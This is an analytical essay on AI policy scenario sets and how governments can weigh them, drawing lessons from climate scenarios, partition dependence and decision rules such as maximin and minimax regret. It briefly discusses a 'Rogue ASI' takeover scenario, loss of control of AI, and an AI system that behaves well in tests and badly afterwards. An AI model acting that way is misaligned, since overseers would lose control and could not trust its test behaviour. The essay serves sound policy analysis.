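The current set has seven scenarios, with names such as High, Medium and Very Low. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues give none of them a probability in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (2026). They acknowledge that other researchers have made probabilistic projections of emissions, but think these rely on methods and subjective judgements that aren't widely shared in their field.

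The scenarios' designers do make some judgements of likelihood, which amount to a partial ranking without numbers. They call the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, so they are calling the likelihood of SSP5-8.5 negligible, or at least too low to matter for their purposes. They designed High to be "as high as plausible" and Very Low to have as little warming as plausible, and they expect people to consider both less likely than the scenarios in between.

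The team also tried to prevent a repeat of the confusion over RCP8.5. It dropped the baseline with no climate policy. In High, governments roll back their existing policies, and the team states that this isn't business as usual. Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of RCP8.5, describes High as exploratory and not a reference scenario. In Medium, policies stay as they were in 2025, and the team warns that this isn't the "most likely" scenario. Some readers will probably treat it as the forecast anyway because of its name and middle position.

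All seven scenarios leave out the damage that climate change will do to economies and ecosystems, partly so that other researchers can add it later without counting it twice. The team therefore considers High plausible only on the assumption that warming does no harm. That assumption is certainly false, and High is the scenario in which warming would do the most harm.

The highest scenario is now much lower than it used to be. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the top scenario from each generation through the same simple climate model:

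| Highest scenario | IPCC report | Central estimate for 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI, from the 2000 set | 2007 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | 2013 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2021 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | expected 2028 or 2029 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

Solar panels and climate policy explain only part of the fall. SSP5-8.5 is about 1.7°C warmer than the path the world is on under current policies. Hausfather estimates that about 0.7°C of this gap comes from real progress, and that the rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never particularly likely. Anyone who took that scenario for business as usual would now think the world had made more than twice as much progress as it has.

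Hausfather has criticised this use of the scenario for years, so he isn't a neutral judge. His estimate also depends on what people should have expected before the progress happened, and the scenario came with no probabilities to check that estimate against.

Assigning probabilities might not have prevented the trouble. Renewable energy grew much faster than experts expected, so in 2011 they might well have given RCP8.5 too high a probability. But others could have disputed that estimate and lowered it as solar power got cheaper. Instead, researchers treated RCP8.5 as the default for years, and nobody had to defend a probability for it.

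### What carries over to AI

Readers could misread AI scenarios in the same way. "Progress Continues", one of the OECD's four scenarios, would require a great deal of further investment and research, but its name makes it sound like what will happen if nobody does anything unusual, and a busy official could easily make it the baseline. The OECD team can say that it doesn't consider this scenario the most likely, but RCP8.5 wasn't presented as the most likely outcome either. A stronger safeguard would be to say which scenario, if any, comes closest to current trends and policies, so that readers don't have to choose one themselves.

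RCP8.5 was too high, but most of the AI predictions that Todd checked were too slow. RCP8.5 is therefore a poor reason to assume that the most extreme AI scenario in a set is usually overblown.

The biggest difference is that climate scientists can split their problem in two. They don't know how much carbon dioxide people will emit, because that depends on politics and technology. But for any given path of emissions, they can use physics and measurements going back to the nineteenth century to estimate how much the planet will warm. The chance of passing a dangerous temperature is the sum, over all the possible emissions paths, of

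*probability of the path × probability of passing that temperature on that path.*

Climate scientists don't assign probabilities to the emissions scenarios, but they do estimate how likely different amounts of warming are within each one. In Hausfather's analysis, for instance, the Medium scenario has about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. Even a government that dislikes probabilities for emissions can see that the range for Medium in 2100, 2.2 to 3.9°C, overlaps heavily with the range for High. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* includes a warning that warming in High could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate. The temperatures that people studied with RCP8.5 therefore remain possible, even though the highest scenario now has lower emissions.

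For AI, both numbers are missing. The closest equivalent would be an estimate of how much harm a given level of AI capability would cause, with capability in place of emissions and harm in place of warming. No tested model makes this estimate. The British "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" scenarios have the same capability score, but countries cooperate closely in one and hardly at all in the other. The office can't look up how often that level of capability leads to each result, because no country has reached it. The record of capability is also short, and METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete go back only to 2019.

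It would also be harder to keep the two halves separate for AI. Climate modellers can ignore the effects of warming on emissions and still learn something useful, because the warming from a given emissions path is worth knowing even if the path is a little unrealistic. But AI that speeds up AI research directly changes how capabilities grow, and a serious accident could lead governments to stop that growth. AI scenarios that left out these effects would lose much of their purpose.

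Climate scientists also had time to correct their mistake. Hausfather and Peters published their article nine years after RCP8.5 appeared, and the new set of scenarios replaced RCP8.5's successor six years after that, with most of the century still to come. If officials misread an AI scenario for 2030 and take even half as long to notice, 2030 will already have passed.

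## Do published AI scenario sets stay unranked?

The main AI scenario sets don't assign numerical probabilities to their scenarios, but they still contain judgements of likelihood. Most of these appear where readers wouldn't look for a ranking, such as in a list of key findings, a footnote or the choice of which futures to leave out.

Hobbs and colleagues come closest to leaving their scenarios unranked, but they report that their experts mostly expected something like the two middle ones, "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". Only some of the experts thought a stall was plausible, and only some thought AI could match or surpass people by 2030. Others doubted that AI would reach human abilities even within decades. A reader can therefore roughly rank the middle two scenarios above "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Accelerates".

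The OECD team was right to report what the experts expected, but it left this out of the executive summary. A minister who reads only the summary will learn that the experts had little confidence in their predictions and agreed that no scenario could be discounted, but not which scenarios they expected.

The paper also calls AGI and superintelligence "speculative potential variants" of the fastest scenario, then concludes that every variant is plausible. Both descriptions can be true, since there may be good reasons to expect something nobody has observed. But a busy reader may skip those pages because the variants are labeled "speculative".

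The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar range of futures, from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration. This isn't independent confirmation, because the OECD team interviewed Bengio as one of nine experts and thanks five members of the safety report's writing team for their input.

### Forecasts among the key findings

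The Government Office for Science says the likelihood of its 2026 scenarios is outside the scope of its report. In its key findings, however, it forecasts that a few companies will keep dominating the development of the most advanced AI until 2030, that AI will become the main source of growth in British productivity, and that global competition will continue.

The forecast about a few dominant companies contradicts one of the office's own scenarios, "Open Frontier", in which many companies and countries compete to build the best systems by 2030. If the office expects the market to stay highly concentrated, it must think this part of the scenario is less likely than the alternative. A department deciding whether to sign a ten-year contract with one American supplier would want to know that, but it would have to work it out by comparing the findings with the scenarios.

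The foreword's claim that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030 is also hard to reconcile with "Slow Burn", in which AI barely raises economic growth and causes "less disruption than expected". That phrase is a judgement of likelihood too, because it implies that most people expect more disruption.

Another finding is that commercial and security pressures drive rapid and extensive adoption "in most futures". This describes the set correctly, since three of the five scenarios have high adoption scores, but a reader could easily take "most futures" to mean "probably". The majority depends on which scenarios the office chose. If it had written a second version of "Slow Burn" and dropped "Transformation Economy", most of its futures would have had limited or moderate adoption.

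The office based its findings on research and expert advice as well as the scenarios, so it may have good reasons for these forecasts. Readers would benefit if the office labeled them as forecasts and said which scenarios they make less likely.

The Centre for Future Generations says it chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought and not only because they were plausible. Yet its *The future of AI* lists among its main takeaways that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The Centre's press release went further, with the headline *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. In the release, the Centre explains that significant transformation lies ahead in every scenario it examined.

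All five scenarios are disruptive, but this shows only that the Centre didn't write a calm one. The Centre also argues that today's AI could change society a great deal even if it never improved. That is reasonable, but it supports calling business as usual "unlikely" much better than calling it "impossible". In "A bright winter", an ending of the Centre's own "Plateau" scenario, most people have time to adapt and come to see AI as just another tool, which a European official might reasonably call business as usual.

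### How three reports treat a stall

The sets differ most clearly on whether AI might stop improving. A stall is one of the four main scenarios in the OECD set. The British set, published four months later, has no stall scenario, because even its lowest capability score is for AI much better than today's.

A third set includes a stall that its authors consider very unlikely. It came from a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report on the workshop, ask readers to set aside what is most likely for a while and consider what would happen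 if each scenario came true. They describe five:

- AI Stall: AI in 2030 is barely better than today's, but more reliable.
- Precarious Precipice: AI improves quickly but still falls short of AGI.
- Hypercompetition: two or more companies or governments control artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities.
- Hyperpower: one company or government controls the only superintelligence.
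- Rogue ASI: nobody can control superintelligence.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the assumption behind "AI Stall" "highly unrealistic given recent trends" in a footnote. They included the scenario to mark the lower end of the range and to show what could happen if existing AI spread without further progress. They think criminals and terrorists could still do serious damage with it.

This is a good reason to include an unlikely scenario, and it makes the stall more useful to a reader than the OECD's version, which gives arguments on both sides but no verdict. The British office left out the stall, which amounts to treating its probability as too low to matter. That may be correct, but a department that wants to know whether it is overspending on AI has no scenario to test its spending against. The office hopes its set will become a shared baseline across government, so the same gap could appear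 in every department's plans.

Leaving out a future doesn't always mean that someone thinks it unlikely. For example, the Centre for Future Generations dropped harmless open-weight models, and the first British set left out favourable futures. In its report on that set, the Government Office for Science wrote that a more positive future wasn't implausible, and that it was "implausible to imagine" that the British government would do nothing to bring one about by 2030. But all five scenarios assumed the government would do nothing, so by the office's own account none of them was plausible as a complete description of the future.

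The office also asked members of the public how plausible they found each scenario. This question was odd because the scenarios contain no British policy, and participants may have been judging whether the government would let such things happen.

### Which scenarios should governments act on?

Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that governments should act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because of their "increasing plausibility". If "plausible" only meant "worth planning for", a scenario's plausibility couldn't keep increasing once it had passed that test, so they must mean that the evidence for these scenarios is getting stronger or that their probability is rising. They also note that choosing 2027 or 2035 instead of 2030 would shift the probability distribution over levels of AI capability, so they evidently think such a distribution exists, though they don't say what it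 is.

Their best argument for acting is that even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5%, the consequences would be so great that governments would be irresponsible not to have a plan. This argument doesn't require the full probability distribution. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can both accept it, though they would still disagree about how much to spend and which precautions to take first.

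Choosing between the three superintelligence scenarios requires more information than the 5% chance that superintelligence arrives. Two of the three assume that people can control it, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider highly unlikely, at least if it arrives soon. They included these two because some companies and politicians hope for that outcome. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, and we assume for illustration that people would have a one-in-ten chance of controlling it, then "Rogue ASI" has a probability of 4.5%. "Hypercompetition" and "Hyperpower" together have only 0.5%, even though they make up two of the three scenarios.

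This matters because the scenarios call for different policies. For "Hyperpower", Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest favouring whichever developer is best able to resist a takeover by a small group. For "Rogue ASI", they want governments to be able to stop anyone from building superintelligence until there is good evidence that people can control it. A government that gave all three scenarios equal attention would spend most of its time on who should control superintelligence, even though its advisers thought that probably nobody could control it.

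The report's choice of scenarios reflects another forecast. It discusses a path on which AI has reached roughly human level by 2030 but doesn't include it as a scenario, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this state would be very brief. Developers could run many copies of such a system at high speed and soon reach superintelligence. The OECD's "Progress Accelerates" scenario describes AI at about human level in 2030, with superintelligence as a variant. If Cass-Beggs and da Mota are right, that scenario might last only months, and governments should plan mainly for what follows. This is one of the most important disagreements between the two reports, but it isn't apparent from their lists of scenarios alone.

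### Partition dependence

Readers who are given no probabilities may infer them from the number of scenarios. Psychologists have studied a similar habit, called partition dependence, in which people's probability estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided. People tend to start by giving each listed case the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people lists of reasons why a car might not start. One group got a fairly full list, with headings such as the battery and the fuel system, and a last heading for all other problems. They put about 8% of failures under that last heading. A second group got a list with several headings missing. They should have moved the missing causes to "all other problems", raising its share to about 47%, but they gave it only about 14%.

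Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found that forgetting the removed causes, and the other explanations they tested in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, couldn't fully account for the effect. In five studies, people's probabilities leaned towards an even split over whatever list they had been given. People who knew more about the subject did this less, but even leading experts in decision analysis did it to some extent. Ulrich Sonnemann and colleagues (2013) later found the same pattern in prediction markets, where traders had money at stake.

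To show how much difference this could make, the table takes the three sets discussed for including or omitting a scenario in which AI progress stalls. It sorts their scenarios into broad kinds of future and gives the probability each kind would have if a reader treated all the scenarios in a set as equally likely. The sorting is rough because the sets define their levels of AI differently.

| AI in 2030 | Hobbs and colleagues | Government Office for Science | Cass-Beggs and da Mota |
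|---|---|---|---|
| Little better than when the set was written | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Better, but still behind people at some important cognitive work | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Level with people or ahead at nearly all cognitive work | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The 25%, 20% and 60% in the bottom row come from how each group divided up its scenarios, not from evidence about AI. The OECD wanted one scenario for each pace of progress. The British office wrote two scenarios for slower progress and two for continued progress. Cass-Beggs and da Mota merged the middle paths into one scenario and split superintelligence into three because they thought governments were neglecting it. Superintelligence was one of the five paths in their original list, so its share rose from 20% to 60%.

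Few readers would split the probability exactly evenly. A simple model of partial adjustment is

*stated probability = w × (the even share) + (1 − w) × (what the reader would otherwise believe),*

where *w* is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the list pulls on the reader. Suppose an official would otherwise give the bottom row 10%, and *w* is 0.5 (both figures are invented). After reading the OECD paper she would say 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 10% = 17.5%. After the British report she would say 15%, and after the Canadian one 35%. Her estimate after the Canadian report would be more than twice her estimate after the British one, though she had learned nothing new about AI.

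These exact figures aren't a reliable guide to how people read scenario sets, because Fox and Clemen asked for probabilities on lists that covered every case without overlapping. Scenario sets leave gaps and overlap, and their readers may never think of a number. A good report also contains evidence that should change a reader's mind. But the effect is probably strongest in people who don't know the subject well, and the British office wrote its scenarios partly for officials who aren't specialists.

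Counting scenarios can be especially misleading when a team updates its set. The first British set gave two of its five scenarios the top score for capability, while the 2026 set gave it to only one. A reader who treated these counts as odds would conclude that very powerful AI had become half as likely, even though the office says AI "advanced dramatically" in that period. The office had also rewritten the scale, so the two counts aren't comparable. It added "Augmented Growth" to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, so the addition isn't evidence that an economic boom has become more likely.

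The Centre for Future Generations gave each of its five scenarios two endings. It does not claim that "Loss of control", one of the two endings to "Take-off", has a 50% chance if AI takes off or a 10% chance overall, though readers might infer those figures by treating the scenarios and endings as equally likely.

An official can check how much a list of scenarios affects her estimates by also answering the question without the list. She could first divide 100% among the OECD's four scenarios, and a week later estimate the chance that AI will match people at nearly all cognitive work by 2030. If she gave "Progress Accelerates" 25% but answers the direct question with 8%, she should find out why before using either number.

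### Names and order

A scenario's name can also suggest how likely it is. The first British set called its slowest scenario "AI Disappoints", which implies that people expected more. "Precarious Precipice" describes roughly the pace of progress from 2022 to 2026, with very high economic growth and widespread, if uneven, prosperity, but its title suggests a disaster, so a finance ministry could assume it was meant for the army.

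Scenario names can be inaccurate as well as suggestive. In one of the two endings to the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau", a huge training run succeeds, AI agents suddenly become much more reliable, and hackers use them to cause chaos. A reader who relied on the title would miss one of the more alarming stories in the set.

It's unclear how much a scenario's name affects how likely people think it is for AI scenarios. The best evidence is the "business as usual" label on the climate scenario RCP8.5. Names based on a measurement, such as "AI completes month-long tasks", would be harder to misread but also harder to remember.

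All of the recent sets discussed here start with the slowest progress and end with the fastest. This order is easy to follow, but a workshop that runs late may not reach the most extreme future. The first British set began with "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and ended with "AI Disappoints", so a group that ran out of time would have missed the slow future instead. Facilitators can easily solve this by having different groups start with different scenarios.

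### Sets that rate likelihood openly

In *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control*, Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey (2023) used a form of morphological analysis and surveyed experts from government and the private sector about the likelihood and impact of possible developments. The experts were more confident about a future with many interacting AI systems than about one with a single powerful agent.

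Keeping likelihood and impact apart lets a reader see that a future is on the list because it would be terrible, and not because anyone expects it. In the British set, "Take-Off" could be there for either reason. The disadvantage is that the ratings depend on which experts answer and when, and a survey from 2023 is already old for AI. (A later section covers surveys that put probabilities on whole scenarios.)

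A team that doesn't want to run a survey can still say why it included each scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do this for their least realistic assumptions, mostly in footnotes, but the explanation would be more useful beside the scenario's title. For "AI Stall", the note could read: "We think this is very unlikely, but we included it to show what existing AI could do if it spread."

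## How can a choice be made across scenarios without probabilities?

A minister who has read the OECD's four scenarios still has to pick a policy. She may distrust every probability people offer her, or her colleagues may reject the ones she believes. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing without probabilities. The rules often lead to different policies, and the results depend heavily on which scenarios and options are listed.

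### Five rules

Every rule starts from a table with a row for each option and a column for each scenario. Each cell holds a score, *v(a, s)*, for how well option *a* would turn out in scenario *s*.

- Dominance: *a* dominates *b* if *v(a, s)* ≥ *v(b, s)* in every scenario and *v(a, s)* > *v(b, s)* in at least one. Planners can then drop *b*.
- Maximin: find each option's worst score, min *v(a, s)* over all scenarios, and choose the option whose worst score is highest.
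- Minimax regret: the regret of *a* in *s* is the best score any option gets in *s*, minus *v(a, s)*. Find each option's largest regret and choose the option for which it is smallest.
- Satisficing: set a pass mark *t*, count the scenarios in which *v(a, s)* ≥ *t*, and choose the option with the most passes.
- Equal weighting: add up the option's scores, divide by the number of scenarios, and choose the highest average.

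Dominance is the least controversial decision rule, but it assumes that the choice doesn't affect which scenario happens. Suppose waiting scores one point more than restricting AI in every scenario. Waiting dominates, but restricting AI could still be the better policy if it made the worst scenario much less likely. The scenarios should therefore describe things the government can't control.

A government that treats human control of AI as a fixed commitment would first remove any option that breaks that commitment, then apply a decision rule to the rest.

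### Three policies, four scenarios

Suppose a government is choosing between waiting for more evidence, restricting AI development early, and preparing in stages. All the scores are invented.

| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Worst score | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Early restriction | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
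| Staged preparation | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5.25 |

No policy dominates another. Under maximin the government would restrict early, because its worst score would be 3 rather than 2 or 0.

To apply minimax regret, the government compares each option's score with the best score in the same column. If AI stalls, waiting scores 10 and early restriction scores 3, so restriction has a regret of 7. If AI accelerates, restriction scores 7 and waiting scores 0, so waiting also has a regret of 7. Staged preparation has regrets of 3, 2, 0 and 5. Its largest regret, 5, is lower than any other option's largest, so the government would choose staged preparation, whereas under equal weighting it would wait.

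Satisficing could support any of the three options, depending on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 3, only early restriction passes in all four scenarios. With a pass mark of 5, staged preparation passes in three scenarios and the others in two each. With a pass mark of 7, waiting passes in two and the others in one each.

Without the "stalls" scenario, early restriction has the highest minimum score (4), the lowest maximum regret (4) and the highest average (about 5.7), so it is the best choice under maximin, minimax regret and equal weighting. The OECD set includes a stall scenario but the British set of 2026 does not, so two governments comparing the same policies by the same rule could reach different decisions because they had read different reports.

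If planners dropped the stall scenario because they thought it too unlikely, a minister who applies maximin to the remaining scenarios still relies on their judgement of probability, even if she chose maximin to avoid using probabilities.

The scores also contain forecasts, such as the prediction that early restriction would work well if AI accelerated, and they depend on a judgment about how bad a 0 is. If waiting while AI accelerates could mean permanently losing control of AI, the score should perhaps be −10 or much lower. At −10, the average for waiting falls to 3, and staged preparation has the highest average.

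### Where the rules go wrong

Under maximin, only a policy's worst case counts. A government that followed it would prefer a policy that scores 4 in every scenario to one that scores 10 in three scenarios and 3 in the fourth. That could be sensible if anything below 4 were a catastrophe, but otherwise the government would be giving up six points in each of three scenarios to gain one point in the fourth.

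Whoever decides which worst cases to include therefore has a lot of power over the choice. Suppose someone adds a fifth scenario in which early restriction provokes a war, with restriction scoring 1 and the other two policies scoring 3. The worst scores are now 0 for waiting, 1 for restriction and 2 for staged preparation, so the government would switch to staged preparation. It would do so even if the chance of that war were one in a million, as long as the planners had been persuaded to call it plausible.

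Minimax regret is less pessimistic, but its choice between two policies can depend on what other options are considered. Suppose an adviser adds a total ban on advanced AI, which scores 10 if AI accelerates and 0 in every other scenario. The ban's largest regret is 10, so a government using this rule would not choose it. But the ban raises the best score in "accelerates" from 7 to 10, which raises the largest regret of staged preparation from 5 to 8. The largest regret of early restriction is still 7, so the government would now choose restriction, even though neither policy's scores have changed. An adviser who wanted restriction could therefore get it by proposing a ban that the government would never choose.

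Leonard Savage developed minimax regret and knew many of its faults. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) summarises his objections: the rule often fails to identify a single best strategy, it counts a view the same whether one person holds it or a hundred do, and people can manipulate the result by misstating their beliefs. Savage recommended it as a rule of thumb for groups that are vague about their probabilities but certain that even the largest loss from some strategies would be acceptably small. In the table, the lowest maximum regret the government can achieve is 5 on a scale of 10, which is hard to call small.

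The result of equal weighting depends on how planners divide up the futures, as the three British trajectories showed. If they split "accelerates" into two scenarios with the same scores, the averages become 4.4 for waiting, 5.4 for restriction and 4.6 for staged preparation, so restriction scores highest. Copying a column doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret. The equal-weight result in this example is also fragile because moving five percentage points from "stalls" to "accelerates" is enough to make early restriction the best policy.

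Satisficing matches the way many officials think, since they often have a target to meet and little reason to exceed it. But it treats a near miss the same as a disaster, and counting the scenarios in which an option meets the target gives every scenario equal weight.

The rules can still be useful despite these faults. If several of them lead to the same policy, and adding a scenario or an option doesn't change that, the minister can be fairly comfortable with it. In the table the rules disagree, so she needs a view about likelihood or a better policy.

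### Break-even probabilities

The minister may not need a precise view. Suppose for the moment that AI will either stall or accelerate, and let *p* be the probability that it accelerates. The expected scores are

- waiting: 10 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 10 − 10*p*
- early restriction: 3 × (1 − *p*) + 7 × *p* = 3 + 4*p*

The expected scores are equal when 14*p* = 7, so *p* = 50%. Above that, early restriction has the higher expected score. An official who puts acceleration at 60% and one who puts it at 95% disagree widely about AI, but both can support restriction because they only need to agree on whether the probability is above 50%.

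People on opposite sides of the line will still disagree, but their disagreement matters less the closer they are to it. At 45%, waiting scores 5.5 and restriction 4.8, so choosing the wrong policy loses 0.7 points. At 90%, waiting scores 1 and restriction 6.6, so the wrong choice loses 5.6 points.

Staged preparation has an expected score of 7 − 5*p*, and for every value of *p* at least one of the other two policies has a higher one. Minimax regret would still select staged preparation, because its largest regret over these two scenarios is 5, against 7 for each of the others. A minister who wants the best expected score should be suspicious of that choice, since no belief about *p* could justify it, but someone who mainly wants to avoid looking foolish afterwards might accept it.

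With all four scenarios, there is a boundary instead of a single break-even point. Waiting beats early restriction when

*7 × P(stalls) + 4 × P(slows) > 2 × P(continues) + 7 × P(accelerates).*

The number in front of each probability is the difference between the two policies' scores in that scenario. Officials could choose between waiting and early restriction without agreeing on any of the four probabilities. If they all think a stall is more likely than acceleration, and that slower progress is at least half as likely as continued progress, then waiting must have the higher expected score. Staged preparation could still beat both. If "continues" has a 50% chance, "stalls" and "slows" 20% each and "accelerates" 10%, staged preparation has an expected score of 5.8, against 5.6 for waiting and 5.1 for restriction.

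The same method helps when a model leaves out one side of a decision. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2025) compared an economy that limits AI to assisting people with one that allows AI agents to work autonomously. In his model, which assumes that developers have solved AI safety and alignment, the economy with agents was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. He calculated that giving up the agents would be worthwhile only if it brought benefits outside the model, such as safety, worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP, depending on how people feel about risk.

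A reader can turn that into a break-even probability. Suppose a failure to control AI agents would wipe out the gain and cost 20 times annual GDP (an invented figure). With the lower estimate of the gain, the break-even chance of failure is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 20), or about 6%. With the higher estimate, it is about 12%. Someone should therefore favour the agents if they think the chance of failure is 1%, but not if they think it is 30%. If failure meant human extinction, the loss would be far greater and the break-even probability far lower.

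### Robust Decision Making

The rules so far take the scenarios and policies as given. Robust Decision Making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses computers to search for scenarios in which a policy fails, then helps people design a better one. Its users look for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, rather than the best strategy for an expected future.

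The analysts and the people affected by the decision first agree on four lists: policies they could adopt, uncertainties they can't control, ways to measure success, and relationships that connect the other three. A computer model uses the relationships to calculate the results of one policy under one combination of uncertainties. The analysts run the model hundreds or even millions of times, look for the futures in which a promising policy does badly, change the policy, and run the model again.

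They usually measure failure by regret, either as the difference from the best available score or as a share of that score. The choice of measure can change which option comes out ahead. In the table, early restriction's largest relative regret is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%, when AI stalls. Staged preparation's is 5 ÷ 7, or about 71%, when AI accelerates. Restriction therefore narrowly wins on relative regret, although staged preparation won on plain regret. This is one reason Robust Decision Making doesn't end with a single calculation.

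Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and pollution over the 21st century. Fixed emissions targets failed in many futures because they were sometimes ruinously expensive. The team then tried a "Safety Valve" policy, which aimed to stop emissions growing but relaxed the target if the cost passed 1% of GDP. This policy did much better in futures where the target was hard to meet.

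The team next had the computer search for the policy's worst case. It found a scenario in which people in poorer countries were extremely sensitive to pollution. The relaxed target protected economic growth there, but the pollution led to waves of epidemics. A policy with loose but unbreakable targets also did badly, though less so. Lempert and colleagues called this scenario perverse, partly because future leaders in it cared nothing about human health. They also warned against throwing it out, since perverse things do happen.

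They dealt with such cases by calculating break-even odds at the end. The Safety Valve had high regret in 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. They found the policy that did best on average in those 51, and calculated that it would become the better choice overall if each of the 51 were nearly 10 times as likely as each of the other futures. At exactly 10 times, the 51 would have a combined probability of 510 ÷ (510 + 2,227), or about 19%.

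A politician can answer this question much more easily than she could put a probability on every uncertainty in the model. She only has to decide whether she thinks a particular kind of trouble is that likely. But the calculation treats futures within each group as equally likely, and the analysts chose the range of each uncertainty. If they had included more extreme values for vulnerability to pollution, more of the futures would probably have failed. This is the same problem with equal weighting on a larger scale, though analysts can at least vary the ranges and report whether the answer changes.

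Lempert and colleagues think leaving out an important future is a worse mistake than including an impossible one, because people can examine the suspicious cases later and remove them. If no one does, one absurd future could decide the policy under maximin, or under minimax regret applied mechanically.

### Scenario discovery

In scenario discovery, analysts test a policy first and then write scenarios from the conditions under which it failed, whereas most planners write scenarios first and then test a policy against them.

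Under the scheme discussed earlier, a British institute has eight weeks to test each leading AI model before release. Suppose analysts simulate 1,000 futures, the scheme fails in 200 of them, and the analysts want a short description of those 200 (all the numbers here are invented). One common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice, such as those with the slowest AI progress, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the futures left. It might produce this description: "AI's abilities double at least every four months, and companies use new models internally for at least three months before release."

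Suppose 150 futures fit that description and the scheme fails in 120 of them. The description then has a density of 80%, the share of its futures that are failures, and a coverage of 60%, the share of all 200 failures that it captures. Analysts could narrow the description further to raise its density, but this would usually lower its coverage. The other 80 failures might need a second description, perhaps about foreign developers who refuse to cooperate.

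Each description becomes a scenario. These scenarios show officials more precisely what would make this scheme fail than a general set such as the British one can. But a different policy would fail under different conditions and need its own scenarios, so departments would lose the common baseline that the Government Office for Science wants them to share.

A computer can also find only failures that its model allows. If the model has no way for an AI system to behave well in tests and badly afterwards, the analysts will never see the scheme fail for that reason, however many futures they run. Lempert and colleagues recognised this problem and asked RAND experts to invent surprises that might defeat the Safety Valve policy. The experts suggested a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in a virtual world and care about nothing familiar to us. The team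 changed the model to include each surprise and found that the policy mostly held up. An AI project would need such experts even more, because so many of the possible failures have never happened.

### What an AI application had to assume

In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) applied Robust Decision Making to automation. His economic model separates horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks that people do, from vertical automation, in which already automated tasks become more productive. He tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives in thousands of simulated futures, which varied in factors such as how quickly automation spreads, how much productivity improves and how far tasks depend on one another.

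All of the best combinations included strong incentives for vertical automation, whether the goal was growth or limiting inequality. Sytsma suggests pairing these incentives with moderate limits on horizontal automation, particularly for a government that wants to maintain past growth rates and control inequality. Very fast growth was harder to achieve and required more specific combinations of technology and policy.

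The result is useful because it doesn't depend on one forecast of automation. But using it requires telling the two kinds of automation apart, and Sytsma says researchers still need better ways to measure the difference in real firms. Without them, a subsidy for "improving automated processes" could easily pay for replacing workers.

The study also judges policies by income growth and inequality. A policy that made AI systems harder to control would score no worse on these measures unless the harm affected incomes. Sytsma measures robustness as the probability that a policy achieves the desired outcome across the simulated futures. That probability comes from how he sampled the model's inputs, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that the policy will succeed in the real world.

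Such work seems to be rare. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, recommends these methods for AI policy groups, and its author knew of nobody using them in AI governance. Sytsma's study is an exception, at least for economic policy. The proposal compares the method to preparing for the board game Othello by testing a simple strategy on billions of games and finding that it does badly in the endgame. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Othello has exact rules and nobody has comparable rules for how China would respond to an American AI lead.

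Another danger, according to the proposal, is that policy groups using versions of the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas today they at least make different ones.

### Hedges

When rules disagree, the best response may be to design a new option rather than argue about which rule to use. Suppose the government in the worked table could wait and also set up an emergency plan for losing control of an AI system. The plan lowers the score by half a point in every scenario and adds 4.5 points if AI accelerates. Waiting with this hedge would score 9.5, 7.5, 3.5 and 4. Its worst score is 3.5, its largest regret is 3 and its average is about 6.1, so it beats all three original policies under maximin, minimax regret and equal weighting.

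*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends judging this kind of spending by how useful a capability would be across many futures and by whether it offers cheap protection against the most severe ones. Without the second criterion, a capability for stopping a runaway AI system could rank near the bottom, because it would be useless in nearly every future.

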